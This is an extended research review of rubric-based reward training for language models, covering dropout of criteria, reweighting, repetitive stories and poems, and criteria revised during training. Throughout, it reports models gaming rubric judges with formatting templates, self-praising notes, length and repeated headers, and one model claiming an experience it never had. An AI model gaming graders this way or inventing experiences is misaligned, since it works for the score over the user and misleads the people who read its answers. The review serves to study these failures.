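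Dropout makes an answer's advantage noisier when its lead comes from one criterion than when it comes from many. Suppose one answer is ahead by 1 on a single criterion, and another is ahead by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. At *f* = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 0.5. The first answer's advantage is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Noisy updates slow learning, so the researchers suggest that dropout holds back tricks aimed at one criterion more than broad improvements.

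They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism, and there is good reason to doubt that it explains how dropout protects against templates. A template that satisfies many criteria resembles the second answer, so dropout adds little noise to its reward. The late answers in the fixed-rubric runs seem to have been templates of this kind, since their headers and lists satisfied structural criteria across many prompts.

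The formula also doesn't explain why 50% was the best dropout rate in the medical runs. The factor *f*(1 − *f*) is largest at 50%, but once GRPO rescales the advantages, the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the average, which keeps growing as *f* increases. The formula gives 40% and 60% the same variance, yet 40% did slightly better than the fixed rubric and 60% slightly worse. The researchers think that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that makes an answer good.

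### Several criteria for one requirement

Omitting criteria independently has little effect on a requirement that appears several times in different words. If *r* criteria always get the same verdict, independent draws remove all of them with probability

$$f^{\,r}$$

whereas a method that treats them as one block removes them together with probability *f*. For three such criteria at *f* = 0.5, the probabilities are 12.5% and 50%. While even one copy remains, the model still earns a reward for the same behavior.

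To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues took eight ResearchQA questions, with 16 late answers to each, and randomly omitted some of the judge's verdicts. Omitting about half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variance in the reward, so the partial reward had a correlation of about 0.89 with the full one. Eight questions are a small sample, but the result suggests that dropping criteria independently varied the rubric much less than the 50% rate implies.

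Block dropout is meant to correct this. Before training, it uses an embedding model to group similarly worded criteria within each rubric. During training, it keeps or removes each group as a whole. The researchers estimate that this raises the share of variance removed to about 30%.

The blocks group criteria by subject matter, which makes omitting them less useful against heavy formatting. In the dice rubric, the requirement for headed sections shares a block with a criterion about logical order, but the requirement for LaTeX is in a block of its own. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, the titled section and the numbered list are in separate blocks, each with other criteria on the same medical point. Heavy formatting could therefore still earn points from one block when the other is omitted. If one block contained all the formatting criteria, omitting it would remove that reward entirely,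 but nobody tested this.

### Gains and how far to trust them

The table shows gold scores at the best checkpoint and averaged over steps 400–600, when the fixed-rubric models were declining.

| Model and rubric | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, fixed | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B, 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
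| 8B, 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, fixed | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B, 30% dropped | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 4B, 50% dropped | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Randomly omitting criteria (dropout) hardly changed the best scores but reduced how far scores fell later. The benefit was largest in science at 8 billion parameters, at 6 or 7 points. At 1.7 billion, only the 30% dropout rate helped in medicine. Block dropout added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late averages, depending on the model and subject.

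The gains at 8 billion parameters came mostly from criteria about substance. In medicine, accuracy, completeness and attention to context improved more than communication did. In science, criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact improved two to three times as much as those about examples or generic qualities. Randomly omitting criteria seems to have kept the models answering the question longer into training.

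Randomly dropping criteria did not stop the decline, however. The 8-billion-parameter science model lost 21.5 points from its peak under the fixed rubric, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped, and 16.4 with 50% dropped. When Yang and colleagues continued the fixed and 50% runs to two full passes through the prompts, the dropout models stayed ahead.

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated only the 4-billion-parameter medical setup. Its two runs with 50% independent dropout had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the fixed-rubric model, so dropout gained 3 points in one run and nothing in the other. Block dropout appears to beat independent dropout by 2.8 points in this setup only because the comparison uses the later run of each kind. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

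Identical setups differed by 3 points, which is more than any medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The dropout models beat the fixed-rubric one at all 11 checkpoints in that medical comparison, but those checkpoints come from the same few runs, so they can't replace repeated training. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are about twice the 3-point difference and more convincing, though nobody has measured how much the science runs vary.

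The results for different dropout rates also look noisy. The next table gives the late medical scores at 8 billion parameters. False credit is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

| Share of criteria dropped | Gold score | False credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| 20% | 28.7 | 39.5 |
| 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| 40% | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 |
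| 60% | 27.7 | 37.8 |

False credit fell fairly steadily as the dropout rate rose to 50%, but the gold score dipped at 40%, for no obvious reason. The 60% run ended early, so its average covers only steps 400–540. Because scores tend to fall late in training, the shorter period probably raises its average.

The gains may come from shorter lists of criteria rather than changing ones. The model sees each prompt once during the first pass through the data, so removing a random half of the prompt's criteria is the same as using a shorter fixed rubric. The same prompt gets a different list only in the second pass. Yang and colleagues do not report the necessary control, a run that removes half the criteria once and never changes the selection. They do compare the longer runs after the first pass at equal levels of false credit. The dropout model had the higher gold score at every such point in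 medicine and at nearly every one in science, where its average lead was 1.6 points. But without the control, this lead could also be due to shorter lists.

### Giving more weight to the criteria that vary

Another way to change the reward during training is to keep every criterion but adjust the weights. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does this, called POW3R. They argue that the model learns nothing from many important criteria at a given moment, because all of its answers meet them or none does. POW3R therefore shifts weight toward criteria that some answers meet and others fail.

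*RuACT* (2026) uses a simplified version of the rule, which multiplies each weight by

$$a_j=1+2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of answers in the group that meet criterion *j*. A criterion that half the answers meet counts 1.5 times as much as before, and one that all or none meet keeps its weight. Suppose 8 of 16 answers have headings, and only one explains a difficult medical point. The multipliers are 1.5 for the heading criterion and about 1.12 for the medical one. Reweighting has made headings more important relative to the harder and more useful achievement.

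Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R with three starting models on two datasets, and it did better than ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons. Ordinary GRPO needed 2.5 to 4 times as many steps to reach the same level. They measured success by the rubrics themselves, using the average reward and the share of prompts on which an answer met every required criterion.

On the medical questions in the dropout study, POW3R did worse than the unchanged fixed rubric. Its late gold score was 27.0, against 28.2 for the fixed rubric, and its false credit was 42.2%, the highest of any medical run at this size. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game. The two sets of results are compatible, since a method can raise rubric scores and still lower the quality of answers to other questions. If POW3R also learns faster, it may reach the declining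 phase sooner.

But a deficit of 1.2 points in one run is weak evidence, because two identical dropout runs differed by 3.1. The test also left out parts of the method. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that POW3R averages the reward over categories of criteria and smooths its multipliers over time. RubricHub has no category labels, so the team skipped the averaging over categories. They also recalculated the multipliers from scratch for each group instead of smoothing them. Including the category averaging might not have helped, since Xia and colleagues' chat model did worse when they averaged categories equally without standardizing them first than when they used an ordinary weighted sum.

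### A second team's results

Xia and colleagues also ran rubric dropout, to compare it with their own method of balancing categories. They trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub with GPT-4.1 mini as judge and 8 answers per prompt. They used 6,400 prompts per subject and 32 per step, so 600 steps covered the data three times. The judge therefore scored answers to each prompt against several different selections of criteria, which makes this a better test of varying the criteria than a run of 1.3 passes. The table gives average scores over steps 400–600.

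| Benchmark | Fixed rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Balanced categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Randomly omitting criteria beat the fixed rubric on all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, which is the best reason to think that its effect on quality is real. But balancing the categories did even better in chat and science while using the complete rubric in every step, so random omission is evidently not the only way to limit the damage, and perhaps not the best.

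The science collapse did not recur in the second run, where the ResearchQA score under the fixed rubric averaged 79.6 late in training, 0.4 below its peak. In the dropout study, the 4-billion-parameter model fell from a peak of 63.2 to a late average of 41.6. The two teams used different training judges, numbers of prompts and scoring, so it is unclear why the second run was more stable. Dropout raised scores even where the fixed rubric had caused almost no decline, and it raised the peaks too, so its benefit may have less to do with preventing a late collapse than the first study suggests.

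*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason to expect dropout to help only a little, although it doesn't test the method. In its medical runs with a fixed rubric, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. More than half of the drop therefore came long before step 240, where the gold score peaked in the dropout study. Appropriateness and the gold score are different measures, though, because the gold judge used each question's own criteria, which reward coverage more. Dropout also still adds up the remaining criteria, and the paper attributes the loss to this addition.

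### Whether the answers stayed varied

The main evidence on variety is policy entropy at 8 billion parameters. In the science runs, it averaged over steps 300–600 0.295 with the fixed rubric, 0.347 with independent dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. The medical runs had the same order with smaller differences. Yang and colleagues conclude that the dropout models' answers stayed varied rather than converging on a single template.

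The entropy figures don't support so strong a conclusion. At 0.295 per word, a thousand-word answer could still take about 10<sup>128</sup> equally likely forms, all of which could follow one layout. The higher entropy under dropout could likewise come from looser wording within an equally rigid structure.

Repetition within a single answer also lowers entropy. After a model has written the same header several times, the words of the next copy are almost certain. If two models wrote in the same way, except that 15% of one model's text consisted of such copies, that model's average entropy would be 15% lower, which would account for the whole difference between 0.347 and 0.295. The late science answers under the fixed rubric contained repeated headers and ran to the length limit, so some of the difference probably reflects repetition within answers rather than similarity between them.

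The training scores give another reason for caution. Late in the medical runs at 8 billion parameters, the model with 50% dropout earned 97.6% of the full-rubric reward on its training prompts, almost the same as the 98.0% under the fixed rubric. Some of those rubrics require headings and lists. If the criteria in the nursemaid's elbow rubric count equally, an answer without the titled section and the numbered list loses at least 12.5% of the reward. Since the dropout model averaged 97.6%, it must have lost that much on fewer than one prompt in five. Unless such requirements are rare, the judge must still have found that the model met most of them. Dropout may therefore have kept more content between the headings without removing much of the formatting that the rubrics required.

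The researchers could have tested within-prompt diversity directly. To study the overlap between criteria, they had saved answers from late in training for both the fixed-rubric and the 50% dropout science models, 16 for each of eight questions. But they don't report how alike the answers in each set were. They could also have counted headings in those answers to see whether the layout changed from one question to the next. Xia and colleagues didn't measure variety either, so for now the only evidence that random omission preserves it is the entropy figures and one team's description of its models' answers.

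## Rubrics for creative writing and a less formulaic tone

When models lose variety in mathematics and programming, some of what they lose is wrong answers. That hardly applies to fiction, where a story about a baker is no more correct than one about a diver, so repetition is more clearly a loss. Three studies from 2026 measured repetition in stories and poems. None tested a rubric reward, but they show how repetitive a model's writing can be before anyone trains it on a rubric for style.

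### The same names, words and openings

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave five versions of the request "Write a story" to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI (the developer of Olmo). Each model answered each version 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

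To find the source of these words, the researchers compared the stories with published novels and with the training data of Olmo 3. The table shows occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

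Names such as Elias and Elara are most common in the post-training fiction, but even there they are far rarer than in the models' own stories. About 3.8% of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the preference data (DPO) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno therefore point to preference data, and they speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, but they leave the cause open.

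With β = 0.01, a reward advantage of about 0.05 would raise the share of such stories from 3.8% to 88.3% at the KL-penalized optimum. This is only an illustration, because the share in the training data may differ from the share in the starting model's stories.

The evidence implicating preference data is incomplete, however, because the researchers counted words only in the preferred story of each pair. Preference optimization learns from the difference between the two stories, so an Elias in the preferred one matters only if the rejected one lacks him. The SFT data also contain the most stories with an Elias in absolute terms, 2,092 compared with 548 in the preference data. Sampling stories from Olmo after each training stage would be a more direct test.

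Models also repeat themselves in poems, though they differ more in which words they repeat. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open models, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. Nineteen models wrote the prompts so that no single wording would shape the results. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

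The models can produce many more words and rhymes than they usually do. Even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In 1,442 published human poems, the top 1% made up about 12%. The human collection is far smaller, which probably exaggerates the gap, because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more of the common ones. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy rather than incapable. They tested only finished models, so they can't attribute the repetition to any stage of training.

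### Which stage flattens a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did compare stages. They are a different team from those behind RubricHub and *The Choice of Divergence*. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a public website, and cut each one off after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of its text. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model then continued each opening five times. The original ending served as the human comparison.

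To measure a story's rhythm, the researchers computed the embedding distance between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A passage with distances of 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6 scores about 0.28, and one with four distances of 1.0 scores zero. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content and measured how much the stories varied and how far they were from human writing as a whole. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

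| Measure | Human | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In this model, SFT mainly made different stories sound alike, reducing the variation in style between them by 86%. It reduced variation among the five continuations of the same opening by only 17%. DPO mainly made those continuations more alike, removing about half of the variation that remained. Reinforcement learning, again with rewards from checkable tasks, changed little.

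The 86% drop overstates the harm. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' did, and the researchers describe some of this variation as sprawl. They also gave the base model only the opening but gave later versions an instruction in chat format, so part of the drop may come from the prompt. Emotional tone also moved past the human level. About 47% of the base model's sentences conveyed conflict, compared with 20% of the human ones and 7.5% of the final model's.

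The best evidence that the final model had a house style comes from comparing the three collections. The measured distance between the human collections reached 0.61, with *The New Yorker* far from the other two, but the distance between the final model's continuations of them never exceeded 0.01. The model wrote in nearly the same style for every collection, even though each opening showed the author's style, which is a loss of across-prompt diversity. Li and colleagues stress that they can't identify the cause, since annotators' tastes, instruction data or the reward could each produce this loss.

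### Rubrics against the assistant's voice

If ordinary training produces a house style, a rubric might correct it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, tried this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples from a system of more than 10,000 rubrics. They report that the resulting model, Rubicon-preview, sounds less "AI-like" and less didactic.

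One of their rubrics describes a style called Plain Narrative. A judge gives the answer a score from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria:

- The voice should accept life and death calmly, stay with concrete physical details and understate emotion.
- Insights should emerge from experience instead of a lecture, and the story should value ordinary life without romanticizing it.
- The language should use short, plain sentences, natural speech and specific details, and avoid excessive polish.

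The judge also penalizes clichés and any hint of artificiality. A more general rubric for creativity and empathy also discourages formulaic writing but rewards "linguistic sophistication" and "rhetorical artistry", so a model trained on both has to meet two rather different standards for good prose.

Huang and colleagues trained the model in two phases because they found that some goals worked against each other. A model trained only on creative and empathetic tasks lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests. One trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They therefore trained first on strict instructions, checking the answers with programs and fixed rubrics, and then on creative and social tasks, with rubrics written for each example. Before and between the phases, they removed prompts on which the model already scored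 very high or very low.

Besides adding up scores, they used a rule under which failing a critical criterion could cancel the rest of the reward. They also made further improvement on a criterion count for less once its score was high, which should weaken the incentive to overdo a single feature, such as sensory detail.

### Banning a habit

In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues collected answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks they found and wrote a filter for later training. The filter gives a reward of zero to any answer that contains praise of the user's question in the first sentence or praise of the answer itself anywhere, including a closing note about how complete or well structured it is. The researchers say the filter prevented sudden spikes in reward, which made longer training possible.

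A ban like this can be very effective against a rare habit. Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers score 0.8 and the other scores zero because it opens with praise. Under GRPO, the answer that scored zero gets an advantage of −3.87, and the others get +0.26. But the ban treats all other openings the same. If the model replaces "Great question" with a scene at dawn in every answer, the filter has worked as intended, but the openings are as uniform as before.

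Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a large open model, describes a similar ban. Kimi K2 judged pairs of its own answers against rubrics for clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and additional rules prohibited answers from opening with praise or explaining why they were good. The developers acknowledge that these rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, because they discourage hedging and favor a single clear response. The developers don't measure this effect, but it illustrates how removing one habit of tone can encourage another.

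### Different from the default, or different from each other

Rubicon-preview's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Its creative writing score rose from 77.8 to 81.9. The largest gain, 13 points, came on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points instead of 5.2. None of the seven benchmarks measures how much a model's answers differ from one another.

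The evidence for a better tone is mostly a set of sample answers. One question was when in life the model had felt most alive. The untrained model replied that it has no such experiences, suggested some that people have and asked for the user's story. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with a body that was "a symphony of ache" and a mountain that responded "like a whispered secret". This answer doesn't sound like the default assistant, but it breaks the rubric's own demands for short sentences and unpolished prose, and it claims an experience that the model never had.

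Such a change of style doesn't necessarily make the answers more varied. Suppose that before training, 90% of a model's answers to personal questions are polite disclaimers and 10% are stories of revelation in nature, and that training reverses these percentages. Two randomly chosen answers would be of the same kind 82% of the time both before and after training.

Applying both style measures from *Narrative Flattening* to Rubicon-preview and its starting model would show whether the rubrics added variety or only replaced one style with another. The instruction to avoid formulaic writing doesn't guarantee variety, because the judge sees one answer at a time. It can detect a familiar cliché, but not an ending that the model repeats across many stories.

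### Hints from missed criteria

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, tried to help the model discover kinds of writing that it rarely produces by itself. Ordinary rubric training tells the model how well an answer scored but not which criteria it missed. Their method uses the judge's individual verdicts to write a hint:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge checks them against the full rubric.
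2. The method gives each criterion a priority, its weight multiplied by the number of answers that missed it, and adds up to five of the highest-priority criteria to the prompt.
3. The model writes eight more answers with this hint.
4. The method keeps only the hinted answers that score above the average of the original eight, and trains the model to produce them from the original prompt, without the hint.

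The last step concentrates on words that the model would have been unlikely to choose on its own. If *p* is the probability of a word without the hint, the method multiplies the usual push toward imitating it by

$$\frac{\gamma}{p+\gamma}$$

With *γ* at 0.1, as in these experiments, a word with probability 0.01 gets 91% of the usual push, and one with probability 0.9 gets 10%. Ordinary GRPO trains on the original eight answers at the same time. The hints stop early, after 80 of 280 steps in the 4-billion-parameter model's writing run, and GRPO continues alone.

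Whether this adds variety depends on what the rubric requires. In the dice example, all eight answers are correct, but six are prose and two have headings and LaTeX. The prose answers miss only the two criteria about form, so the hint would be to use headings and LaTeX. The method would keep answers that followed the hint, because they would score 1.0 against an average of 0.906, and drop prose answers, which would score 0.875. Without the hint, this format would spread more slowly because the prompt doesn't mention it. On a writing prompt, a missed criterion might instead require an unusual perspective, and the same mechanism could introduce something new.

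### What happens when the hints disappear

RuscaRL (2025), an earlier method, also puts rubric criteria into the prompt. It shows the model more of the rubric for some answers in a group than for others, and gradually withdraws these hints during training. Unlike the newer method, it compares all the answers in a single GRPO group, whether hinted or not. If four hinted answers score 0.8 and four unhinted ones score 0.5, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages everything the model wrote without hints, including good sentences.

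Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with all these methods on RubricHub's writing prompts. Each score below is the average of three evaluations of a single trained model.

| Training | WritingBench, 4B | CreativeWriting-V3, 4B | WritingBench, 14B | CreativeWriting-V3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 70.9 | 43.3 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.8 | 38.7 | 62.5 | 42.8 |
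| RISE-RL | 72.2 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 71.0 |

At 14 billion parameters, RuscaRL's score on CreativeWriting-V3 fell from 64.94 to 42.78. This is a severe loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether the stories became more alike. The same method, however, more than doubled a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a chat benchmark. The drop in creative writing also comes from a rival team's reproduction, and RuscaRL's developers might have tuned it better.

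The researchers suggest that the model learned to write for prompts that contained the rubric and struggled when the rubric was gone. They show training curves for two runs, 4B on writing and 14B on chat. In both, the reward collapsed after about 100 steps, when most of the hints had disappeared, and never fully recovered. They also tested their own hints inside a shared GRPO group, which did worse than the separate treatment on all four writing and health benchmarks. That supports the explanation, although neither training curve comes from the run with the 22-point fall.

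Showing the model different hints does not guarantee good or varied writing. In RISE-RL's writing run with a 14-billion-parameter model, early hints raised policy entropy from 0.9 to 3.5. When the researchers kept the hints throughout the run, entropy stayed high but the writing score ended 2.8 points below its peak, so some of the extra randomness evidently did not benefit readers.

### What the rubric did to the prose

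Training with the ordinary rubric reward raised the larger model's WritingBench score by 13.7 points but did not change its CreativeWriting-V3 score. Both benchmarks use rubrics, but WritingBench's criteria are written for each prompt, much like those in the training data, while CreativeWriting-V3's criteria cover general qualities of fiction. This resembles the medical results, where models improved most on criteria similar to those they trained on.

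In the detailed CreativeWriting-V3 scores, ordinary rubric training made the model's stories more ornate. It raised the score for following instructions from the untrained model's 15.95 to 16.66, and the judge found the stories slightly more creative. But coherence and elegance declined, and the scores for three faults rose: meandering from 6.99 to 8.26, purple prose from 7.82 to 8.84, and overwrought writing from 8.38 to 9.71. RISE-RL lowered all three below the untrained model's level, so rubric training doesn't have to make fiction more ornate.

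In one set of sample stories, the trained models wrote something closer to a template. The prompt asked for a scene from the life of a Roman gladiator, with sensory details, politics and no combat. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model wrote a continuous story with a title. After ordinary rubric training, the model added a word count and a note on how the story covered the political context, the sensory details and the inner conflict. The RISE-RL model divided a short story into titled sections, from "Morning Rituals" to an epilogue, and ended with a bulleted list of smells, sounds, sights, emotions and political themes. Both trained models also included a fight.

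These additions would help a judge with a list of criteria, because they state outright what the story is supposed to convey, but they do nothing for a reader. Rubicon's filter would probably catch the explanatory note, which comes close to self-praise, but it would miss the section headings. One story from each model is too few to show how common the additions are. The RISE-RL story still earned the highest overall score of the set, 14.1 compared with 12.1 for the untrained model's, so the benchmark did not penalize the additions enough to keep it from ranking first.

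### Comparing six stories with six others

Hou and colleagues also measured variety directly, which few studies of rubric rewards have done. For each of the 32 prompts in CreativeWriting-V3, they had the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, the one with ordinary rubric training and the RISE-RL model each write six stories. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge to compare two sets of six at a time, with the models' identities hidden. They showed it every pair of sets in three random orders.

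The judge considered language, organization, narrative perspective, tone and imagery. Organization includes openings, paragraph structure and endings, so the test covers much of what people mean by a template. The judge's instructions were to ignore similarities that the prompt required and to give no credit for superficial changes of name or place, such as replacing Elias with Marcus.

For each dimension, the judge gave a margin from −3 to +3, where 1 means slightly more varied and 3 substantially more. It also gave a separate overall margin, and the headline result uses only this one. The researchers averaged it over the three orders and converted the average, *δ*, into a score between 0 and 1:

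$$s=\frac12+\frac{\delta}{6}$$

They averaged each model's scores over its two opponents and over the prompts to get *S*, and expressed the gain relative to the untrained model:

$$G=\frac{S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

RISE-RL's 5.8% gain is an increase in its score from the judge, not in the amount of variety in its stories. If the untrained model scored 0.5, which represents a tie, RISE-RL scored 0.529. The average margin would then differ by about 0.17, roughly a sixth of the margin for a rating of "slightly more varied".

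The gain also doesn't show that RISE-RL beat the untrained model in the judge's direct comparisons, because each score includes the comparison with ordinary rubric training as well. If the untrained model tied with both of the others, and RISE-RL beat ordinary rubric training by 0.35, RISE-RL would score 0.529 and the untrained model 0.5, which is the same 5.8% gain.

The gain or loss from ordinary rubric training would be the most useful number for judging fixed rubrics, but Hou and colleagues don't state a percentage for it in their text. It also can't be worked out from the other result, which is consistent with either a gain or a loss. The three models' scores must average 0.5, so ordinary rubric training scored below the untrained model if the untrained model scored above about 0.49, and above it otherwise.

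The test can also miss stock endings. The judge received at most the first 6,000 characters of each story, about the length of the thousand words that the gladiator prompt requested, so a closing inventory like the one in the gladiator story could appear in all six answers without affecting the result. And because the judge compared only stories written for the same prompt, the test could not detect whether a model divided its ghost stories, romances and Roman scenes into the same titled sections.

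## Rubrics that change during training

Rubric dropout can only remove criteria that someone wrote before training began, so it can't address a habit that nobody expected. Other methods add new criteria during training, based on the model's current answers. A new criterion could penalize a stock form of answer soon after it appears, but it could also increase the reward for using headings.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method in detail. DR Tulu-8B is an open model for "deep research": searching for sources in several steps and then writing a long report with citations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 worked examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then trained it with GRPO for 4,000 steps on about 9,000 questions.

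### From eight answers to new criteria

In DR Tulu, each question has a permanent list of criteria. For most questions, a model wrote this list before training from the results of a web search. Each question also has an active list, which changes whenever the question comes up:

1. The policy writes eight answers, searching for sources as it goes.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, their search results and the existing criteria, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a fact that the list doesn't yet cover. Negative ones penalize a fault, such as copying whole passages from a source to make the citations look accurate.
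3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on both lists, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. A filter calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores on each active criterion. It removes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most the five with the highest.

If a share *p* of the answers meets a yes/no criterion, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This value is 0.5 when four of the eight answers meet the criterion, 0.33 when only one does, and zero when all or none do. The filter therefore favors criteria that split the group evenly, much as POW3R's weights do. Training went through the questions about 14 times, so each active list was revised about 14 times, roughly once every 275 steps.

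Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from human-written rubrics. Their method, OnlineRubrics, compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt at every step. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy one step earlier. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight after duplicates are removed. The new criteria apply to only one update, and the next time the prompt is used, the method starts again from the human-written rubric.

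One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the two could produce a criterion that penalizes irrelevant remarks.

A third system, HarnessRL, revises the rubric only after diagnosing a fault in it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that planted bonuses in the reward, have a model examine each criterion's scores and history. If the answers that meet a criterion share only something superficial, such as extra length, the model labels the criterion spurious and proposes to rewrite, reweight, split, merge or delete it. A critic then regrades the same eight answers under the proposed rubric and accepts the change only if the average score falls by 3.1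 to 28 points out of 100 and the rewritten criteria still distinguish between the answers. The score has to fall because a rise might only mean that the new rubric is easier to satisfy. HarnessRL also changes how often each task comes up and sometimes adds hints to the prompt.

### Gains over a fixed rubric

Shao and colleagues compared their full method with a version that used only the permanent list of criteria. Over 2,500 steps, the fixed version fell up to 2 points behind on an average of three benchmarks, and the gap widened. The reinforcement learning stage raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain probably didn't depend on changing the criteria.

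The content of a fixed rubric made about as much difference. In shorter runs of 500 steps, one general rubric for all questions lowered three of the four benchmark scores and left the average almost unchanged, at 54.8 compared with 54.7 before reinforcement learning. Fixed criteria written from search results raised the average to 56.7.

OnlineRubrics had larger effects on some tests. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column comes from separate runs on expert-written science and mathematics questions.

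| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Same, plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
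| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

The second column is the most informative about form. The fixed rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but adjusting for length removes the entire gain. OnlineRubrics raised the win rate by about 25 points, of which 2 or 3 remain after the adjustment. The new criteria seem to have improved something besides length, but longer answers account for most of the apparent gain.

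HarnessRL provides the most reliable comparison because Wang and colleagues trained every version three times. These are average scores for Qwen3.5-4B, each at its best checkpoint. The held-out tasks use the original rubrics, and the outside benchmarks use their own scoring.

| What changes during training | Held-out tasks | Outside benchmarks | WritingBench alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 | 43.9 | 66.5 |
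| Rubric only | 61.2 | 47.2 | 69.9 |
| Rubric, choice of tasks and hints | 64.5 | 49.8 | 73.0 |
| All three, without the critic | 59.5 | 45.9 | 68.5 |
| All three, without critic or memory | 58.1 | 44.1 | 66.9 |

Revising only the rubric gained more than 3 points. But revising everything gained almost nothing when the system had neither a critic nor a memory of earlier changes, so changing a rubric evidently helps only if the changes are good.

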